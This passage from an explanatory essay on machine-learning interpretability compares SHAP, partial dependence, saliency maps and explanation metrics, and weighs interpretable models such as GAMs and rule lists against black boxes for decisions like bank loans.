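where *c*ⱼ is the partial dependence curve of feature *j*, measured from the average. If the features are independent, the average plus the curves is the closest that any sum of one-feature functions can come to *f* in mean squared error. Mathematicians call this the projection of *f* onto the additive functions. What it loses is exactly the interactions, and its R² is 1 minus their share of the variance. The bank's Model 2, 0.75(A + B) − 0.5, has no interactions, so its curves reproduce it perfectly. The underlying decomposition dates from work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948.

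SHAP cannot exceed this limit once its attributions are averaged into curves. In Model 1, it gives A a share of 3/8 when B is also true and 1/8 when B is false. These average to 1/4, which matches the partial dependence curve. On each of five synthetic data sets with independent features, SHAP scored below partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. But averaging the two shares hides the difference between them, which is evidence of the interaction between A and B. The 0.798 figure may therefore understate how much a full set of individual SHAP explanations conveys.

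### Correlated features

When features are dependent, as real ones usually are, the sum of partial dependence curves may no longer be the best additive approximation of the model. Suppose that, of every 100 applicants, 15 have both features of Model 1, 5 have only A, 5 have only B and 75 have neither. To draw A's curve, the bank sets A to yes for all 100. The model then outputs 1 for the 20 people who have B and 0 for the rest, so its average output is 0.2. With A set to no, the average is 0. B's curve is the same, so the two curves together put an applicant with both features 0.4 above one with neither, although the model's outputs for them differ by 1.

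The curves are too flat because 80 of the 100 imaginary people have A without B, a combination that only 5 real applicants have. R² is 0.58. Multiplying both curves by about 2.2 raises it to 0.84, the highest any sum of two curves can reach here. Rescaling cannot help when features are independent, so an improvement is a sign that they are correlated.

Selbæk and Hammer checked this on synthetic data. When the features were independent, rescaling changed the scores of three of the four kinds of model by less than half a percent and slightly lowered the scores of the fourth, random forests. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled curves still reproduced 90% of the variation in a random forest's output but only 54% of a neural network's. A likely reason, which they did not test, is that a forest's outputs for impossible cases stay within the range it learned from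 real ones, while a network's can go far beyond it.

They estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by 1 to 2% for typical real data. Their own results suggest a larger loss, since rescaling raised the partial dependence score on the real data sets from 0.702 to 0.805, or by about 15%. They also left out one real data set on which partial dependence described a support vector machine so badly that the result dominated the averages. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the remaining 13 data sets. Its advantage seems to come from handling correlation better.

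### Predicting real outcomes

On the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, Selbæk and Hammer also tested how well each predictor forecast the actual outcomes. They used the same measure as the pneumonia study, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
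| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

They take this as support for using a black box with post-hoc explanations, because the bank would keep the extra accuracy and the explanations would reveal almost as much about the outcome as a GAM does. The figures are consistent with this, but interactions are probably the main reason the black box beats the GAM, and a sum of curves cannot contain them, so the explanation omits much of what the bank chose the black box for. A GAM's curves are also its entire decision procedure, whereas the SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's output, and an applicant can't tell whether the missing part decided the case.

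### Heatmaps that survive randomised weights

One-feature curves make little sense for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Researchers usually explain image networks with saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered for the output. In 2018 they often judged a map by whether it looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this was misleading.

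"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps that mark which parts of an image influenced a network's output. It replaced the learned parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps of the plain gradient did change, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced nearly the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any trained model.

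Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions disappeared almost at once. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself remains visible in the result. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had only memorised arbitrary labels.

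Researchers still use the parameter-randomisation check on new explanation methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports maps that changed greatly as the parameters did. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a method called SplitLRP on a network whose last three layers had random parameters. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation was about 1.00, but their similarity on a measure of visual structure was only 0.45 to 0.56.

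Whether a heatmap passes a randomisation test can depend on how it is compared with the map from the randomised network. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its randomised version, which looks like a clear failure, but the brightest tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps and finds that these can differ between a trained and a randomised network even when the heatmaps look alike. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) earlier criticised the practice of randomising from the output layer down.

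Passing the check is also weak evidence of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's parameters as the random seed, would pass.

### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods often conflict, so a bank that tries several on the same decision may not get an agreed result to trust. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One data scientist described a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal.

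Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. One data set contained seven features and a reoffending-risk label for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

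Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On the tabular datasets, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. The first pair measures how fast the output changes with a feature, while the second measures how much the feature contributed to the output. If a risk score is twice the applicant's debt, the rate is 2 for everyone, but the contribution is zero for an applicant with no debt.

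But the practitioners did not choose between methods on such grounds. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted having no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. This removes the need to choose, but methods can agree without being faithful to the model. For an applicant with a steady job and no default, for example, SHAP's attributions don't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, and neither do LIME's at one kernel width.

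The same explanation method can also give different results for equally good models. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks may really rely on different parts of the signal, so the differences may not reflect a flaw in the explanation method. Even so, a doctor should not treat one network's map as a discovery about the heart.

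### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some questions, like whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score.

Suppose a model uses only one feature, income, and an applicant's score is 0.2 above the average. A complete method must give income a share of 0.2, because the shares have to add up to the gap and income is the only feature. The share is 0.2 whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's income, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning a little more would help. If the method is also linear, the argument extends to models with many features, because a feature that doesn't interact with the others must get the share it would get alone.

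The result applies only to classes of models flexible enough to contain both the rising and the falling function. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because if a higher-than-average income has a positive share in a linear model, the score must rise with income everywhere. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so attributions may still be informative about most models that people train. SHAP's score of 0.798 is consistent with the theorem, because Selbæk and Hammer measured average performance on real models and asked about the level of the output, not its direction of change. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete but does describe the effect of very small changes.

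In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when two features are strongly correlated, no method can rank all the features by importance, match the model in use, and give the same ranking after retraining with a different random seed. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. For example, training can produce two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that matches the model in use must therefore differ between the two.

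In a survey of 77 public data sets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68%. When two features play identical roles, either is equally likely to rank higher. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the features can't be separated. This makes the ranking stable, but the average doesn't describe the individual model that made a particular decision.

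### Metrics that favour damaged explanations

Researchers have proposed several dozen metrics for the quality of explanations, and these metrics conflict with one another. Selbæk and Hammer tested six by adding noise to explanation curves or shuffling the values along them. They recorded how often each metric rated the intact explanation above the damaged one, which random guessing would do half the time.

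| Metric | What it rewards | Intact version rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Output changes more when features with large attributions are replaced | 98.0% |
| Rebuilt predictions | Sum of curves matches the model | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanation changes little when the input does | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | Attributions predict the effect of small random changes | 73.8% |
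| Sparseness | A few features get most of the credit | 34.6% |
| Complexity | Credit is not spread out | 32.4% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation a better score. Noise inflates the attributions of whichever features it affects, which concentrates attribution in those features. Neither metric was designed to measure fidelity, but software packages report them alongside metrics that were, so a reader could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation. Infidelity, which is meant to measure fidelity, rated the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 34.7% of the time. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging the curves may favour their own metric, which is built from curves.

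Max-sensitivity did well because noise makes an explanation jagged, but it would give a perfect score to an explanation that never changed. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested such an explanation with a similar measure of stability over time. It was identical for every case and got the maximum score of 1, although a model using its top-ranked features predicted nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored only 0.21 for stability, but a model using its top-ranked features had an R² of 0.87.

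A common test for images starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in order of attribution. If the attributions are faithful, the network's score should rise quickly. Two methods in *qZACH-ViT* did well on tests that alter the image in a similar way, but by some measures their maps barely changed when the network's parameters were randomised. The paper therefore advises caution about their good scores.

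Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be faithful to. Suppose a model estimates a passenger's weight from two readings, one of the passenger and a suitcase together and one of the suitcase alone. The best model subtracts the suitcase's weight from the total, even if heavier people don't carry heavier suitcases. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to features like the suitcase's weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a fault because such features have no statistical association with the target. But nobody could reproduce the model's estimates without the suitcase's weight. The attribution is right about the model but misleading about what makes people heavy, so the choice of metric depends on which of the two the explanation is meant to describe.

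### Narrow questions

A person looking for a fault in a model needs much less than a full account of its behaviour. When LIME showed that a classifier of forum messages relied on the word "Posting", the classifier's builders could delete the word and see whether the predictions changed, regardless of how much of its other behaviour LIME had captured. *Playing the Network Backward* cites work by Pahde and colleagues (2023) that used attributions to find and correct image models' reliance on irrelevant patterns. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other tests. When explanations are used this way, a false lead only means that an engineer runs the model a few more times.

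This defence has limits. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, a saliency map that stays the same when a model's parameters change cannot help anyone find a fault in those parameters. An explanation that shows no fault is also weak evidence that the model has none, because a harmful effect can cancel out in an average or depend on an interaction between inputs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends stating a precise question and answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Checking whether an image model relies on a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs, or 20 seconds for a network that processes a thousand images a second. The second bank could test its model for a suspected shortcut in the same way. A refused applicant has no access to the model, so they can't check the reasons in the bank's letter.

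## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

If the second bank used an interpretable model, its letters could give the actual reasons for a refusal, and nobody would have to measure their fidelity. But many researchers, following Breiman, expect that an interpretable model would make more mistakes, which would cost the bank money. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling steadily as models become easier to explain.

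People usually expect interpretable models to be less accurate because requiring readability restricts the choice of model. A bank that insists on ten rules or fewer searches only a small part of the possible models, and the best model there cannot beat the best model overall. But the bank has only a limited number of past loans to search with, and a flexible method may fit chance patterns in those loans and do worse on new ones than a restricted method would. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy in practice, if at all.

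The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) defines the common view as the claim that, for *some* real tasks, a more accurate model is necessarily harder to explain. The view's best-known critic, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, denies that the trade-off is general, and has mostly worked on tasks where it seems to be absent.

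### Rudin's case against black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data, which means tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or income. Once analysts have prepared such data well, neural networks and random forests often do no better than short lists of rules or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

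Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by reading its models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were sparse, meaning they had few terms. A benchmark on fixed data sets can't measure how much a readable model helps people correct the data.

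Rudin's most famous example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. A program called CORELS, applied to data from Florida, learned a list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

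This list makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, and its result is harder to miscalculate because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is a poor test of whether learned black boxes are more accurate, though. Experts designed it by hand, and people cannot inspect it because the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

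The closest case to the second bank's is a contest on credit data from FICO. According to Rudin's slides for the Philadelphia Fed, an interpretable model was right 73.8% of the time, slightly more often than the best black box, at 73%. First prize went to an even simpler model from IBM, which used six questions and was right 71.8% of the time. On 100,000 applications, the IBM model would make about 2,000 more wrong predictions than the first interpretable model.

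Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. This rule seems easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to prove that no interpretable alternative exists.

### The Rashomon set

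Rudin's explanation of why an accurate model should also be simple starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models *F* as

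{*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ},

where *L* is the training error, *f*\* is the model in *F* with the lowest training error, and θ is a tolerance. If the bank's best model misclassifies 8% of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 9%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in *F* that belong to this set.

A large ratio makes it more likely that some good model is simple. Suppose *F* contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of *F*, the chance that all 526 are bad is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models were good, the bank would need 5,156 simple ones to make that chance as low.

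Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, simple models are not a random selection. Their more general theorem requires every model in the Rashomon set to have a simple model close to it, meaning one with nearly the same outputs. It also requires the error measure to be smooth, so that a small change in the outputs changes the error only slightly. Under these conditions, a large enough Rashomon set contains many simple models.

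The result depends mostly on the first condition. If every good model has a simple neighbour that behaves almost identically, it is hardly surprising that some simple model is almost as good. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. "Simple" in the theorems also means belonging to a smaller class, which does not guarantee that a person could read the model. Their practical advice is more convincing than the theorems. They suggest running several standard methods, which takes little effort, and treating about equal performance across all of them as a sign that the Rashomon set is large and that a readable model is worth searching for.

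Noise makes such ties more common. Two borrowers with identical applications may have different outcomes, and no model can predict both from the applications alone. Semenova and other researchers explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisy outcomes widen the gap between training error and test error, especially for flexible models. Analysts who see this gap when they check their models on held-out data switch to a simpler class. A larger share of the models in that class is good, which the researchers confirmed on 19 data sets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noise favours simpler models even if a complicated process generated the data.

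*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the most recent statement of the argument, requires enough noise and a simple class of models that can represent the complicated class sufficiently well. Predicting loan repayment plausibly meets both conditions. Recognising a frog in a photograph meets neither, because the label is almost never a matter of luck and no short formula in the pixels is nearly as accurate as a good network. The amount of data also matters, because with a hundred times as many loans, a flexible model would be less likely to fit noise and might regain some of its advantage in accuracy.

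### Building a readable model

A GAM for a yes-or-no outcome usually adds up its curves on a scale called log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

log-odds = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ).

Suppose the second bank's model starts every applicant at *b* = 2.0. The refused applicant's income adds 0.3, five years in the same job add 0.2, and the default subtracts 0.9. The total is 1.6, which corresponds to a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. The bank can tell the applicant that without the default, the total would have been 2.5, the repayment probability would have been 92%, and the bank would have approved the loan.

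The curves can have any shape. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used program for fitting GAMs, starts with flat curves and takes the features in turn. For each feature, it fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. After many rounds, the trees for each feature add up to a curve made of steps. The program can also add surfaces for selected pairs of features, such as age and loan size. The resulting model, called a GA²M or pairwise GAM, can represent an interaction between two features, but not one that needs three.

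A sparse decision tree keeps the questions few instead. Rudin describes a method that chooses the tree with the lowest value of

training error + λ × size,

where the size can be the number of endpoints and λ is the error the bank would accept to have one endpoint fewer. With λ = 0.01, the bank might face these choices.

| Endpoints | Training error | Penalty for size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 2% | 16% |
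| 4 | 11% | 4% | 15% |
| 8 | 10% | 8% | 18% |

It would choose the tree with four endpoints. The difficulty is finding the best tree of each size. The standard method is greedy, meaning it picks the most useful question first, then the next, and never changes an earlier choice. It can miss two questions that are informative only together, and produce a much larger tree than necessary. An exact search avoids this but must rule out far more combinations. CORELS, which solves the same problem for lists of rules, took less than a minute on the Florida data because it uses theorems to skip most of the candidates.

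Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared optimal and greedy methods for building decision trees. The optimal method produced much smaller trees that were only slightly less accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The most cited argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The best neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on the same measure as the pneumonia X-ray study. But another model, a set of learned rules, contained the rule that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of death.

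The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had reduced their death rate below the average. A hospital that relied on the rule and sent such patients home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low. The researchers suspected the network had learned the same pattern, and feared it had learned others that nobody had noticed. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression, despite its lower score.

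Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with data on 14,199 patients and 46 features.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| Pairwise GAM | 0.858 |

The interpretable models were the most accurate, although by margins too small to matter much. The pairwise GAM had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it had similar terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could see these terms and remove or redraw them without changing the rest of the model.

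The readable model still learned the effect, and the doctors had to recognise it as misleading. They could not have done so from a high test score, because the test patients had received the same extra care. Removing the asthma term might even lower the score on those patients while making the model safer to use.

### How large is the gap on tabular data?

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. The researchers tuned every model, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no *strict* trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. This conclusion is modest, because a few data sets on which a GAM comes first are enough to refute a strict trade-off. A bank also needs to know how much accuracy it would lose on the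 others.

Other comparisons have found interpretable models less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer's black boxes scored 0.917 on average, against 0.900 for a GAM. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared GAMs with XGBoost, a program for gradient boosting, on 24 data sets. XGBoost did better on 12 of the 14 that involved predicting a number and 5 of the 10 that involved predicting a category. The researchers left every model at its default settings, whereas Kruschel and colleagues tuned theirs. The 2026 paper also proposes a new model to close the gap, which may have influenced the choice of data sets.

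Interactions account for much of the gap. One of the 24 data sets records hourly bicycle rentals. At 8 a.m., the hour adds about 246 rentals to the forecast on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, measured how much accuracy this loses on the same data.

| Model | Typical error (rentals per hour) |
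|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 |
| GAM (EBM) | 99.8 |
| Pairwise GAM (EBM) | 49.4 |
| Best black box | 40.6 |

Adding pairs of features halved the GAM's error and closed most of the gap between it and the best black box. On California house prices, the pairwise GAM matched the best black box, with an error of 0.462 against 0.469. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that GAMs lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly on small data sets.

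Billa and colleagues show that the choice of readable model also matters. They tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets but no black boxes, so their results don't directly measure the trade-off. When the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked clearly, with EBM first and linear models near the bottom. A study that uses linear regression as its only readable model will therefore exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using one. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were too close to rank, whether the researchers scored the final decisions or the predicted probabilities.

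Both studies found smaller differences in accuracy between models when predicting categories than when predicting numbers. The noise argument may explain this, since many yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, depend heavily on luck, but neither study tested that explanation.

Meanwhile, the best black boxes have improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. In a benchmark by the analyst firm AIMultiple, three of them averaged 99.6% on numeric tables with more than 10,000 rows, against 97.0% for XGBoost. On medium-sized tables that mixed numbers and categories, the best foundation model scored 85.5% and the best older model 83.4%. Logistic regression was only 2.5 points behind the leader on small numeric tables but did far worse on small mixed ones. If these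 results hold more widely, a GAM that is as accurate as boosted trees is now less accurate than the best available model.

For the second bank, the evidence supports trying a pairwise GAM before anything more complicated. Molnar and colleagues similarly recommend starting with simple models, using GAMs as an intermediate step, and accepting a complex model only if the gain is both statistically significant and large enough to matter for the task.

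### Images and language

None of these methods works well on photographs, because a single pixel carries little information about what the photograph shows. If the camera moves slightly, every pixel can change even though the object in the picture is the same.

In response to claims that black boxes find "hidden patterns", Rudin argues that an interpretable model could probably find and use any pattern important enough to improve a black box's predictions. Crook and colleagues doubt this for images and language. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for both, but the results were inadequate until networks learned their own features from pixels and words. Crook and colleagues infer that good performance on these tasks depends on patterns too complicated for a simple model. The past failures are a good reason not to assume that a simple model could perform well, though they don't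 prove it impossible. Similarly, weight-sparse language models are easier to read than ordinary ones of the same size, but less capable.

A partial solution is to have a network find meaningful features first. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split a network into two parts. The first part takes a knee X-ray and estimates concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the severity.

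The researchers also tried this on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Knee severity (typical error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concepts trained first | 0.418 | 24.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by between 2 and 7 percentage points. This is probably because doctors grade arthritis by looking for the same signs the model uses, whereas a list of 112 attributes may leave out details that distinguish similar birds. The design also lets people correct the model. Replacing the network's estimates of two knee concepts with the right values reduced the error to about 0.3.

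Only the second part of such a model is readable, because the step from pixels to "bone spurs" is still a black box. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the estimates can also carry extra information about the final answer, beyond the concepts they are labelled with. For example, an estimate of 0.63 instead of 0.61 for bone spurs might encode something about the knee unrelated to bone spurs. A doctor who took the number to be only about spurs would then misunderstand the prediction.

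### Do people understand interpretable models?

So far, "interpretable" has described a model's form, not whether people understand it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people's understanding of models from two areas of public policy. They asked participants to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they felt they understood it. Participants did not understand the interpretable models better than the black boxes. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models also have weaknesses as explanations, and that extra information about a model may confuse people.

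This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a readable form is enough, but it does not make the two kinds of model equivalent. A participant can understand a short summary of a black box perfectly and still be misled if the summary has low fidelity. Results from participants who answer a few questions also may not apply to an auditor who has a week to study a GAM.

Pairwise surfaces seem especially hard to read. In the study of 24 data sets, the researchers also asked 25 people how the bicycle forecast changes with the hour. Participants answered 34% of the questions correctly using a pairwise GAM's heatmaps and 54% using the new model's plots, which show separate curves for working days and days off. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 31% and 65%. The researchers did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may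 account for part of the difference.

Koike similarly complains that the curves and surfaces of existing GAMs are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative allows only smooth hills and dips, each over a pair of features. With 15 of them, the error on the bicycle data was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for the unrestricted pairwise GAM. The unrestricted model nearly matches the best black box on this data, but making it easy to read loses part of that gain in accuracy.

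Correlated features cause a further problem, which smoother curves cannot fix. Suppose age and length of credit history rise together almost perfectly among the bank's applicants. The bank could raise the age curve for older people and lower the history curve by the same amount for people with long histories. Almost every applicant's total would stay the same, but the reasons for the same decision would differ between the two versions.

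Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrated this with artificial data. They made the outcome depend directly on three features, the third of which was nearly the square of a fourth. A GAM with the three correct features had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing the third feature with the fourth raised the error only to 0.539, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer the correct model. Two banks could therefore fit equally good GAMs to the same loans and give a refused applicant different reasons, even if each bank described its own GAM accurately.

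## What happens to explanations when a model is updated?

A single bank can give different reasons for the same decision because it has to keep updating its model, and each new version may use the features differently. An applicant whom the bank refused in March may still be following its advice in September, when the model behind that advice is no longer in use.

### Data drift and concept drift

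Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose 10% of a bank's loan applicants work on short contracts, and 20% of those default. If the share on short contracts rises to 50% but their default rate stays at 20%, the change is data drift. If the share stays at 10% but a recession raises their default rate to 35%, the change is concept drift.

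The bank can detect data drift from the applications alone, but it cannot detect concept drift until it learns who repaid. Data drift makes a model less accurate only if the model was already weak on the cases that are becoming common, whereas concept drift can make even a perfect model wrong. A faithful explanation would then give the bank's real reasons for a refusal, but those reasons would be out of date.

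### What kind of record does an update leave?

DEC's staff changed about 3,100 of XCON's rules a year, and each change was a statement that a colleague could read. Learned models change in other ways, most of which leave no such record.

In periodic retraining, engineers fit a new version of the model to more recent data, test it and swap it in. If they keep the old versions, they can rerun past decisions, but comparing two versions of a neural network shows only that millions of numbers have changed. A GAM is easier to compare, because the bank can plot the old and new curves together and see, for example, that a default now lowers the score by 1.1 points instead of 0.9. But the curves of correlated features, such as age and length of credit history, can shift without changing the decisions.

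In online learning, the parameters change slightly with each new example or small batch, so there may be no distinct versions to compare. To reconstruct a decision, the bank would need a snapshot of the parameters at that moment, or a log of every example in order. Continual updating also worries medical device regulators. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed.

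A company can also change how a language model behaves without changing its parameters, by editing text that the model receives with each request. The best-known example is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. People can read such an edit and easily reverse it. However, the model does not apply the text the way MYCIN applied a rule. The network processes the instructions together with the user's message, and only testing can show what effect they have. A record of the edits therefore shows what the company asked for, which may differ from what the model does.

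### Do old explanations fit a retrained model?

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, which looks for unusual transactions without using fraud labels, on the first 60%. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a transaction a more suspicious score if few splits are needed to separate it from the rest. The other 40% formed four consecutive test windows.

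The data suited the question because the inputs drifted while their relation to fraud seemed stable. In each window, 54% to 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution from the training period. But a separate classifier, trained on the early fraud labels, did about as well on the later windows as before.

Ozechi explained each score with ExIFFI, a method that ranks features by how much their splits helped isolate the transaction. To measure fidelity, he replaced the five top-ranked features with their median values and recorded how much the score changed. A larger change means that those features mattered more to the score. He then tested explanations from the original forest on forests retrained with newer data.

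| Window | Change using fresh explanation | Change using old explanation | Change using random features | Old as a share of fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 77% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 72% |

The old explanations were far better than random choices but consistently worse than fresh ones. The gap did not grow as the data drifted further, which suggests that drift may not be its main cause. Isolation forests are partly random, so even two forests trained on the same data would rank features somewhat differently. Comparing them would show how much of the gap comes from retraining alone. The retrained forests in this test were also trained on all the data up to their window, so they shared most of their training data with the original. The old explanations might fit a model trained only on recent data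 less well.

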